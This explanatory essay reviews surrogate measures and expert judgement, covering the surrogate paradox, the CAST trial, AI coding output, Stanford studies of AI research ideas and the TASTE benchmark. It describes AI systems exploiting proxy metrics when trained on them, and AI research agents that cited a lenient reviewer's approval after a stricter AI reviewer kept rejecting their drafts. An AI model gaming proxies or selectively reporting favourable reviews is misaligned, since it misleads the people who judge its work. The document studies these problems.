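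Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the missed improvements. At 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, and two-week tests could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. This assumes that extra tests cost little, that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones and that the gains add up. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that can keep adjusting an algorithm. The argument doesn't help the Austrian firm that has to decide once whether to enter Poland, because the firm cannot make up for a missed opportunity by testing more countries.

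The firm also lacks a good early measure of its outcome. Two weeks of viewing resemble two months of viewing, but two weeks of sales in Poland, with the warehouse half empty and the staff still in training, are a poor guide to profit in the third year.

### What practitioners have seen

Netflix's experience seems fairly typical. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. Two of the Netflix study's authors also contributed to the workshop report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

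The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The music service Pandora found that the effects of playing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Reversals do happen when a company changes the quality of what people see. Facebook switched off some of its protections, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. The participants also named price changes and games that charge players too aggressively as other examples.

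Reversals may be more common than the participants think. They argued that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers. But they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that teams usually stop an experiment early if it goes very badly, which leaves few long records of harmful changes.

Participants preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones. The short-run version of the outcome is often hard to improve on, and managers are reluctant to trust a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved. Many participants also doubted that ordinary user records could ever satisfy the surrogacy assumption. People with a lot of free time use a platform heavily this week and will still be using it next year, but a change that increases use this week won't necessarily keep anyone on the platform. When researchers checked several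 methods for analysing such records against a 21-month experiment at Pandora, the methods often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

A company can avoid much of this problem by fitting its index on past experiments, where random assignment caused the differences in early results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develops a way to do this using many experiments with small effects. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as its index has components, and few companies have that many. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking surrogates.

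They also warn that a surrogate index can make its users overconfident. Its margin of error is often much narrower than the long-run estimate's, because the predictions leave out much of the random variation in what happens to people later. In the GAIN test, Athey and colleagues report a standard error 35% smaller than the long-run estimate's. Part of that gain in precision is real if the assumptions hold, but the margin of error does not account for the chance that they are false.

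### A surrogate that points the wrong way

A programme can improve a surrogate that has always been associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

Suppose that, in the old data, people who find a job early later earn an average of $100 a day, and everyone else earns $60. A new programme raises the share who find a job early from 40% to 50%. The index predicts average earnings of

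- 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $60 = $76 without the programme
- 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $60 = $80 with it

for a gain of $4 a day. But suppose the programme places people in short-lived jobs, and its participants who find work early later earn an average of only $80. Actual earnings with the programme are then 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $60 = $70, so it costs people $6 a day.

Surrogacy has failed, because a participant with an early job now has worse prospects than a non-participant with one. A smaller failure could also matter, since the programme does harm if its early job-finders earn less than $92, which is only 8% below the old figure.

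A few extra people in bad jobs would not be enough to bring the average down to $80, because if the 40 people in every hundred who would have found work anyway still earned $100, the ten extra job-finders would have to earn nothing. A more likely explanation is that the programme also pushed people who would have found lasting jobs into taking the first job offered. Riverside's "jobs first" approach could have had this effect, although employment there remained higher on average over the nine years.

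More early measurements can help. An index that also included whether people still had a job a year later would probably have revealed the problem. But the analyst has to think of the right measurement in advance and wait another year for it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real and much more serious case. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would prevent deaths. CAST tested this by randomly assigning patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate looked good for the participants.

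NEJM Journal Watch reports the deaths after an average of ten months.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs probably caused around 37 deaths in the trial. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that the drugs may suppress the extra beats at first, but suppressing them does not improve survival and can increase mortality. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to reduce, was 3.6 times as high in patients who took them.

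Doctors would have struggled to discover this harm from ordinary practice. Heart-attack survivors often die, and a doctor who had seen a patient's extra beats disappear would naturally blame the death on heart disease. The trial revealed the harm because it had a control group and counted deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a surrogate that failed in one group will fail in another. CAST enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, but doctors later applied its result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

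### Training an AI system on a surrogate

Athey and colleagues built their index long after the Riverside programme had begun, so nobody had designed the programme to score well on it. But training an AI system to raise an index puts optimisation pressure on that index, which makes the surrogate paradox more likely.

Suppose an AI system can recommend either the job-placement programme from the example above or a slower training course. The course raises early employment only from 40% to 42%, but participants who find early work go on to earn $110 a day. Its true effect is 0.42 × $110 + 0.58 × $60 − $76 = $5 a day. The index counts only the two extra points of early employment, so it predicts a gain of $0.80 a day. A system that maximises the index will therefore recommend the placement programme, which has a predicted gain of $4 a day but a true loss of $6 a day.

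Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index that relies on clicks will overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error. A workshop participant gave a cruder example, in which people who use an app on day 7 of an experiment tend to be using it on day 60. A team could raise the day 7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then no longer predict use on day 60.

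Training on a surrogate index can work. In a test reported in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an algorithm used an index to learn which customers a company should target, and the researchers checked the results against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from estimates that used the actual 18-month revenue. An algorithm trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. A well-built index can therefore be a better training target than raw early results. But a system that can write the advertisements, set the prices and schedule the notifications has many more ways to exploit the index than an algorithm that only chooses which customers to target, and a very capable system may find some that its assessors have never considered.

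AI can also weaken a surrogate without being trained on it, by making one stage of the work much easier. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Commits, which are saved bundles of changes to a program, rose by 40% with tools that suggest code as the developer types, by 140% when agents that work alongside the developer were added, and by 180% when agents that work alone were added as well.

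The increase was much smaller for finished work. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, which are packaged versions ready for use, rose by only 30%. A manager who assumed that releases rise in proportion to commits would have expected a 180% increase. The comparison is slightly unfair because agents that work alone add commits but cannot publish releases. Without these agents, commits still rose by 140%.

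The gap is even wider at later stages. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in the main app stores. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

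Demirer and colleagues think that people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code, test the product and work out what users want. But they cannot rule out the explanation that people have limited time to discover new apps, so downloads might stay flat even if the new apps were better than the old ones. The usage figures also cover whole app stores, so they do not show what happened to the apps of the developers who adopted AI. And developers chose whether to adopt the tools, although Demirer and colleagues found much smaller lasting increases when developers adopted coding tools without AI.

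Whatever the explanation, a company that fitted a surrogate index to its programmers' 2021 records should not use it to judge AI coding tools in 2026. A commit in 2021 took human effort, which people presumably did not spend on projects they never expected to release. The tools have removed much of that effort, so a commit is now weaker evidence that useful software will follow.

The company could refit the index on more recent records, but it would have to wait for the long-run outcomes. For software, the wait might be a few months. For a job-training programme designed by an AI system, a check like the one in Riverside would take nine years.

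In the meantime, an assessor can keep some early measurements out of the system's training. If a company rewards its system for clicks but not for time spent on the website, it can check whether the two still rise together as they did in the past. A rise in clicks alone would suggest that the system has learned to produce clickbait. A rise in both would be only moderately reassuring, since the system may have found a way to keep people on the website without selling them anything.

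## Expert ratings of research ideas before and after the research was done

A surrogate index needs early results, but people choosing between research proposals usually have to decide before there are any. They generally rely on the opinions of experts who have read the proposals. Two Stanford University studies, which together form one experiment, tested how well such opinions match ratings of the finished work. Experts first rated research ideas written by people and by an AI system. Other researchers then carried out 43 of these ideas, spending about 100 hours on each, and a new panel rated the finished projects. The first experts had expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones, but the AI ideas' ratings fell much further once the work was done. The early ratings also predicted poorly which projects would turn out well.

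### Rating the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers each to write one idea for a new prompting method, a way of wording instructions so that an LLM does a task better. Each idea had to fit one of seven topics, such as mathematics or reducing social bias. The writers received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas, and spent an average of 5.5 hours. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so these were probably typical ideas and not their best.

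The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed duplicates to leave about 200, and compared those in pairs to find the strongest. An LLM then rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

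A panel of 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. But the reviewers did not agree very well. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them in half and checked whether both halves put the same ideas in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure for finished papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, was 66%.

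### Carrying out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. The agent's ideas were used in 24 projects and human ideas in 19. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

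The table gives the average ratings of the same 43 ideas before and after this work, on a scale from 1 to 10. "Effectiveness" means expected effectiveness before the work and measured effectiveness after it.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
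| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On the review form, an overall score of 4 means "ok but not good enough" for a major AI conference, and 3 means a clear rejection. The average project was therefore not good enough for such a conference, whoever had the idea.

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. On effectiveness, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas' scores by 0.05 (p = 0.003).

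It is much less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on every final rating, but with only 43 projects, chance could easily explain the gaps (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). It is safer to count each project once, as this test does, because the four or five reviews of a project are not independent. If its experiments failed, every reviewer saw the same failure. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the effectiveness gap significant. Based on the spread of scores implied by the published figures, a reliable test of a gap this size would need roughly 100 projects in each group, or about 20,000 hours of research in all.

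### How well the early ratings predicted the later ones

Inflated ratings can still be useful if they put the ideas in the right order. A funder who knew that AI proposals lose about two points once executed could subtract two points from each and pick the highest scores. Si and colleagues report in their appendix how closely the ratings before and after execution were correlated, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

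| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

All of these correlations are weak. The strongest is negative, meaning the AI ideas that most excited the early reviewers tended to become the less exciting projects. But this could easily be chance, because with 24 ideas the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.10. The interval for the AI ideas' effectiveness runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early ratings may have been moderately informative or even misleading.

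Disagreement between reviewers also makes the correlations look weaker. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in the early and late ratings that reflect real differences between ideas, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

If half the variation in each set of ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.17. A funder could reduce the noise by asking more experts to read each proposal, but in this example even a huge panel could not raise the correlation above 0.34.

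### What reviewers saw only after execution

Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea that, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that this was hard to predict. Almost every reviewer who saw the results took them into account. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with previous work, unsuitable measures of success and high running costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

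One of the AI ideas, "Differential Confidence Mapping", shows how this happened. It aimed to correct the confidence LLMs state in their answers, which is often too high. The system would write easier and harder versions of many questions and ask the model which of two it could answer more confidently, such as the capital of France or France's third-largest city. It would combine these comparisons into a map and use it to adjust the model's confidence on new questions. The first panel gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

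The researcher compared the new method with two much simpler ones. One rescales the model's stated confidence according to how often it has been right in the past. The other repeats the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. On the squared penalty (p − o)², where lower is better, the new method averaged 0.151 at the best setting in the main comparison. Rescaling also averaged 0.151, and repeated questioning averaged 0.141. A more detailed version of the map lowered the new method's average to 0.147, which was still worse than repeated questioning.

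The new method did score highest, at 0.8, on a measure of the model's accuracy when it can skip the questions it is least sure of. Rescaling scored 0.5 and repeated questioning scored 0.7. But at a slightly different setting, the new method scored only 0.6. The second panel still found the idea novel (6.3), but gave it 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall.

The proposal also left out the most important step, which was how to adjust the confidence. Its only instruction was to "develop a method", so the first panel had no formula to judge. The researcher chose to subtract e^(−1100d) from the model's stated confidence, where d is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map. Even at a distance of 0.01, this correction is less than 0.00002, so the map makes almost no difference unless a new question is extremely close to an old one. That may be why the results were so close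 to plain rescaling. A better formula might have produced better results.

### Other explanations for the larger fall

There is little sign that the researchers who received AI ideas did worse work, which would have made the ideas look worse than they were. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups, 3.58 out of 5, and judged the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. The researchers with AI ideas were, if anything, slightly more familiar with their topics. They spent less time on the work, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, perhaps because weak results gave them less to pursue. Of the 66 people who began the task, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute one of these withdrawals to an idea that was too vague to carry out and the rest to personal reasons.

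The researchers also changed about three details of each project's plan in both groups. In six projects, all from AI ideas, they replaced human judging of the model's output with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one of these, reviewers had particularly liked the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and the second panel criticised its absence. But leaving out all six projects barely changes the results.

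Reviewers may be harsher on a finished paper than on a proposal, which probably explains some of the fall in overall scores, since the human ideas' scores fell too, by 0.63 points. But a stricter standard applied equally to both would not make the AI ideas' scores fall further, and the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed.

Luck in the early ratings is a more serious problem. Across all the ideas in the original study, expected effectiveness averaged 5.48 for the agent's own top choices, 5.57 for ideas that one of the researchers picked from its output, and 5.10 for human ideas. Among the ideas that went on to the follow-up, the AI ideas had averaged 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Some of these AI ideas had probably drawn generous reviewers the first time, and a new panel would have rated them lower because of *regression to the mean*, even if nothing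 had gone wrong when the research was done.

If these differences from the full averages were entirely luck, the AI ideas really fell from about 5.5 to 4.13, and the human ideas from 5.10 to 4.78. The AI ideas' extra fall would then be about 1.1 points, so regression to the mean could explain up to 40% of the original 1.8-point figure. It explains almost none of the extra fall in novelty. The AI ideas probably lost more than the human ones, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and the evidence on effectiveness is weaker than p = 0.003 implies.

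The way the agent chose its ideas may account for some of the rest, though neither study tests this. Si and colleagues picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank the ideas because, given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it identified the accepted one 71% of the time. The agent therefore searched about 200 ideas on each topic for those that most resembled papers reviewers like. This optimisation pressure would tend to select proposals that read better than they work. The human writers also wanted to impress reviewers, but few had as many ideas to choose from.

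### A second opinion is still an opinion

The second panel had seen experimental results, so its effectiveness ratings were much better informed. But novelty and excitement are partly matters of taste, and experts often disagree about finished papers too. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

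Citations of the 43 projects, or use of their methods by other researchers, would provide a third measure to check both panels' ratings against. These take years to accumulate and depend partly on how well known the authors are, but they would at least show whether anybody found the work useful. The researchers in the follow-up were free to develop their projects further, and some have published them. One human idea, for getting an LLM to decline a question when its answers in different languages disagree, received only 4.0 overall from the second panel, but a version of it later appeared at a conference workshop. Workshops have lower standards than main conferences, so this does not prove the panel wrong.

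### AI agents that carry out the research

In the Stanford studies, people carried out research ideas that came from AI. Kirgis and colleagues did the reverse, giving AI agents research questions that people had chosen. The questions came from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives a different kind of data from what it was built on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

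They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. The authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents later abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about what did not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that an agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. An assessor who had read only the initial hypotheses would probably have been too optimistic about both projects. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and saw many of the same weaknesses.

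The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which warned them about many of the problems the human graders raised and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also used a more lenient outside reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited that recommendation in their final reports. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the result is only weak evidence that the stricter AI reviewer could stand in for human experts.

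The study was small, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI's self-improvement will soon get out of control. These biases are unlikely to have led the graders to clearly reject good papers, but they could matter more as the agents improve. A grader who has settled on one approach may not recognise a better one, particularly if it is unfamiliar.

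Experts were not very good at predicting the agents' performance either. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate of 30% was reasonable. But of the eleven who described the failures they expected, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

### Predicting which idea will work

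Experts also did badly on a question with a definite answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which method had won on more benchmarks (standard tests of performance). Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

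The specialists agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. An individual's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but each person's vote also counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

GPT-4.1 did better after Wen and colleagues trained it on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the specialists' 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Other LLMs without this training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests it was not just choosing the newer idea, the usual winner in published papers.

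The hardest test used unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues took 33 completed comparisons from the Stanford project, each between a new idea and an existing method, and the model predicted 21 of them (63.6%) correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but does not yet show that the model can predict which new ideas will succeed.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller trained models can match or beat leading general-purpose ones at a similar task, using results from public leaderboards. The paper does not show how much these models would help someone choose what to work on.

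Both papers suggest using these predictors to train AI systems that generate ideas, which would reward the systems for ideas that the predictors wrongly rate highly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives some reason to worry about judges that see only the text of an idea. Li and Chen compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the text alone is not enough to tell.

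A laboratory that relied on such a predictor could check it by carrying out a random sample of ideas, including some with low scores. If the laboratory tested only ideas with high scores, it would find the failures among them but would miss good ideas that had received low scores.

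## A benchmark that takes expert agreement as the right answer

The 43 projects in the Stanford experiment took more than 4,000 hours of work, far too much for a routine check on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026, takes much less work. It tests whether an AI model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems. Nobody carried out the proposals. The benchmark treats as correct the proposal that an experienced researcher confidently preferred, on the evidence that other researchers usually agreed. The best model chose the correct proposal 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would do so 77% of the time.

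The researchers did this work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. AI companies may soon want models to do much of their safety research, and someone first has to find out whether the models can tell good projects from bad ones.

### Building the benchmark

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, infer questions that might have prompted such proposals, and they added some questions of their own. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions. An automated process then cut each set of 80 to three, favouring proposals that the model rated highly and those that resembled the human proposals.

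Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the resulting 135 proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical LLM idea, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Two proposals became a test item if a researcher scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. This produced 166 items, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. One researcher's preferences determine the right answer for 38 of the 92.

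The way the proposals were chosen may make the test harder for models than for people. Opus 4.6 had already filtered out the proposals it judged weakest, which probably removed those with flaws that a similar model would easily detect. Opus 4.6 itself scored 45% on the test.

### What the percentages measure

Baig and colleagues report several levels of agreement, which are easy to confuse. In each case, tossing a coin would give 50%.

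| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 53% | How often researchers preferred the same proposal before discussion, at any level of confidence |
| 49% | The same after discussion |
| 59% | The same before discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence |
| 68% | The same after discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence |
| 77% | How often the right answers in the final benchmark matched scores from other researchers |
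| 83% | The same, for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals |
| 60% | How often the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the right answer |

Each comparison uses the two researchers from the other discussion pair. Partners who have just talked for an hour will give similar scores, so their agreement would show little.

Baig and colleagues credit discussion, combined with the confidence filter, for the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%. But overall agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. It rose only among confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and with about 60 to 70 comparisons in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. Agreement for the researcher who supplied the most answers rose only from 59% to 62%. Perhaps discussion mainly taught people which of their opinions to be confident about. That would still be useful, and averaging the two partners'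 original scores gave only 57% agreement.

The 77% estimate comes from a slightly artificial comparison. Proposals written for different questions often had different reviewers, so Baig and colleagues drew one reviewer's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. The result also depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten appearances. When they dropped pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

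Low agreement among reviewers can hide real differences in quality. In a separate exercise, without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared human proposals with model-written ones and preferred each about half the time. This even split doesn't show that the model writes proposals as well as people do, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Reviewers who chose at random would have produced the same result whatever the quality of the proposals. Baig and colleagues sensibly attributed the even split mostly to noise.

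### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model chooses correctly with probability p on each of n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 92 pairs, that is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about ten percentage points, either way, so it runs from 50% to 70%. Halving that margin would take about 370 pairs. The true margin is probably larger, because some proposals appear in several pairs, which makes the pairs less independent.

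Fable 5's score is even less impressive because it was the best of 19. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. The average across the 19 was 52%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored each proposal separately. But these tests used the same 92 pairs.

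Small changes in the instructions also moved the scores. In the main test, models predicted what a particular researcher had preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 62%, but its score fell noticeably once they removed the proposals that appear most often. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 59% to 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' earlier judgements. The models' explanations suggest that they mostly learned shortcuts from these examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

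The researchers and the models were both told to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on that question 42% of the time, which was a clear mistake. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, although only 18 pairs were of this kind.

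The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but a reader of *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

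### Misreadings, disputes of fact and disputes of value

What discussion can achieve depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The causes fall into three broad kinds, though the share of each is approximate because a model did the sorting.

*Misreadings* account for about 28%. In most, one researcher had misread the proposal. In others, both found the text confusing, or they disagreed about how fully the proposal answered its question. Discussion works well for these because the partners can reread the text.

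*Disputes of fact* make up about 32%. Some arose because one researcher did not know about earlier work, and the other could settle them by naming the paper. In most, the researchers had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique that works on today's models would work on later ones, and only an experiment can settle that. If the researchers agree after discussion, one may have given a good argument or may just have been more forceful.

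*Disputes of value* account for about 21%. Suppose one project will almost certainly produce a modest result and another has a one-in-ten chance of an important one. Two researchers could accept these odds and still choose differently, and they could keep disagreeing after both projects had finished, so the outcome is disputed as well as late. Discussion can clarify how the partners differ, but neither partner has made a mistake that it could correct.

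The remaining 19% had other causes. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple first study of whether attempts to get round a model's safeguards leave traces in its behaviour. Her partner thought the study lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, partly because of research suggesting that such models sometimes lie. Their disagreement was therefore about both values and facts. They agreed to differ, and both kept their original rankings.

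Some of the gap between models and researchers may also reflect the different weights they give to novelty and importance. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' choices followed importance and were almost unrelated to novelty. A model could therefore raise its score by favouring novelty, without getting better at predicting which projects would succeed. Experts in the Stanford experiment rated the AI ideas as more novel at first, but those ratings fell after people carried out the work.

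### When agreement is evidence of truth

Baig and colleagues defend using expert agreement by arguing that only human judgement can assess the tasks that are hardest to check. Other available measures have problems too. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations, and *Proof of Time* tests whether models can forecast citations, awards and benchmark results. These signals exist only for research that has already been published, and a paper may collect citations because its topic is fashionable.

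A benchmark of agreement also has a more modest use, which is to test whether a model can predict what experienced researchers would say. If it could, a laboratory could use it to get quick feedback on hundreds of drafts and save the researchers' time for the best ones. The model would repeat the researchers' mistakes, but the laboratory would be no worse off than if it had asked the researchers themselves.

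The stronger claim is that agreement shows which proposal is better. Suppose that two researchers each have an 80% chance of preferring the better proposal and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time. Agreement of 68% could therefore mean that each researcher is right 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, 77% agreement would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. Removing misreadings and careless scores should raise both agreement and accuracy.

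Now suppose that neither researcher can tell which proposal is better, but each has an 80% chance of choosing the one with the more detailed plan. They still agree 68% of the time. If detail has nothing to do with success, they are right only half the time. Discussion would not reveal the mistake, because neither researcher would object to a preference they share. Checks by more researchers from the same background would not reveal it either. All ten researchers in TASTE came through two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre.

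Another problem is that the filters remove close calls. Of the researchers' 1,071 scores, 72% were 2 or 3, so most proposals were within a point of each other. A benchmark of only pairs at least two points apart cannot measure how well a model handles the choices that funders find hardest. It also does not test whether a model can recognise that both proposals address the wrong question. Chen and colleagues treat choosing which questions deserve evaluation as a separate problem that better judges of existing proposals would not solve.

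Errors in the answers matter more as models improve. If 87% of the answers are correct, a model that always identified the better proposal would score 87%. To score higher, it would have to copy some of the researchers' mistakes, and to score 100% it would have to copy all of them. Nobody knows what share of TASTE's answers is correct, because finding out would require knowing which proposals are actually better.

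### The effective number of judges

A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error as much as averaging 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent judges. This formula restates the error variance of an average, given earlier, as a number of independent judges. As the panel grows, that number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5.

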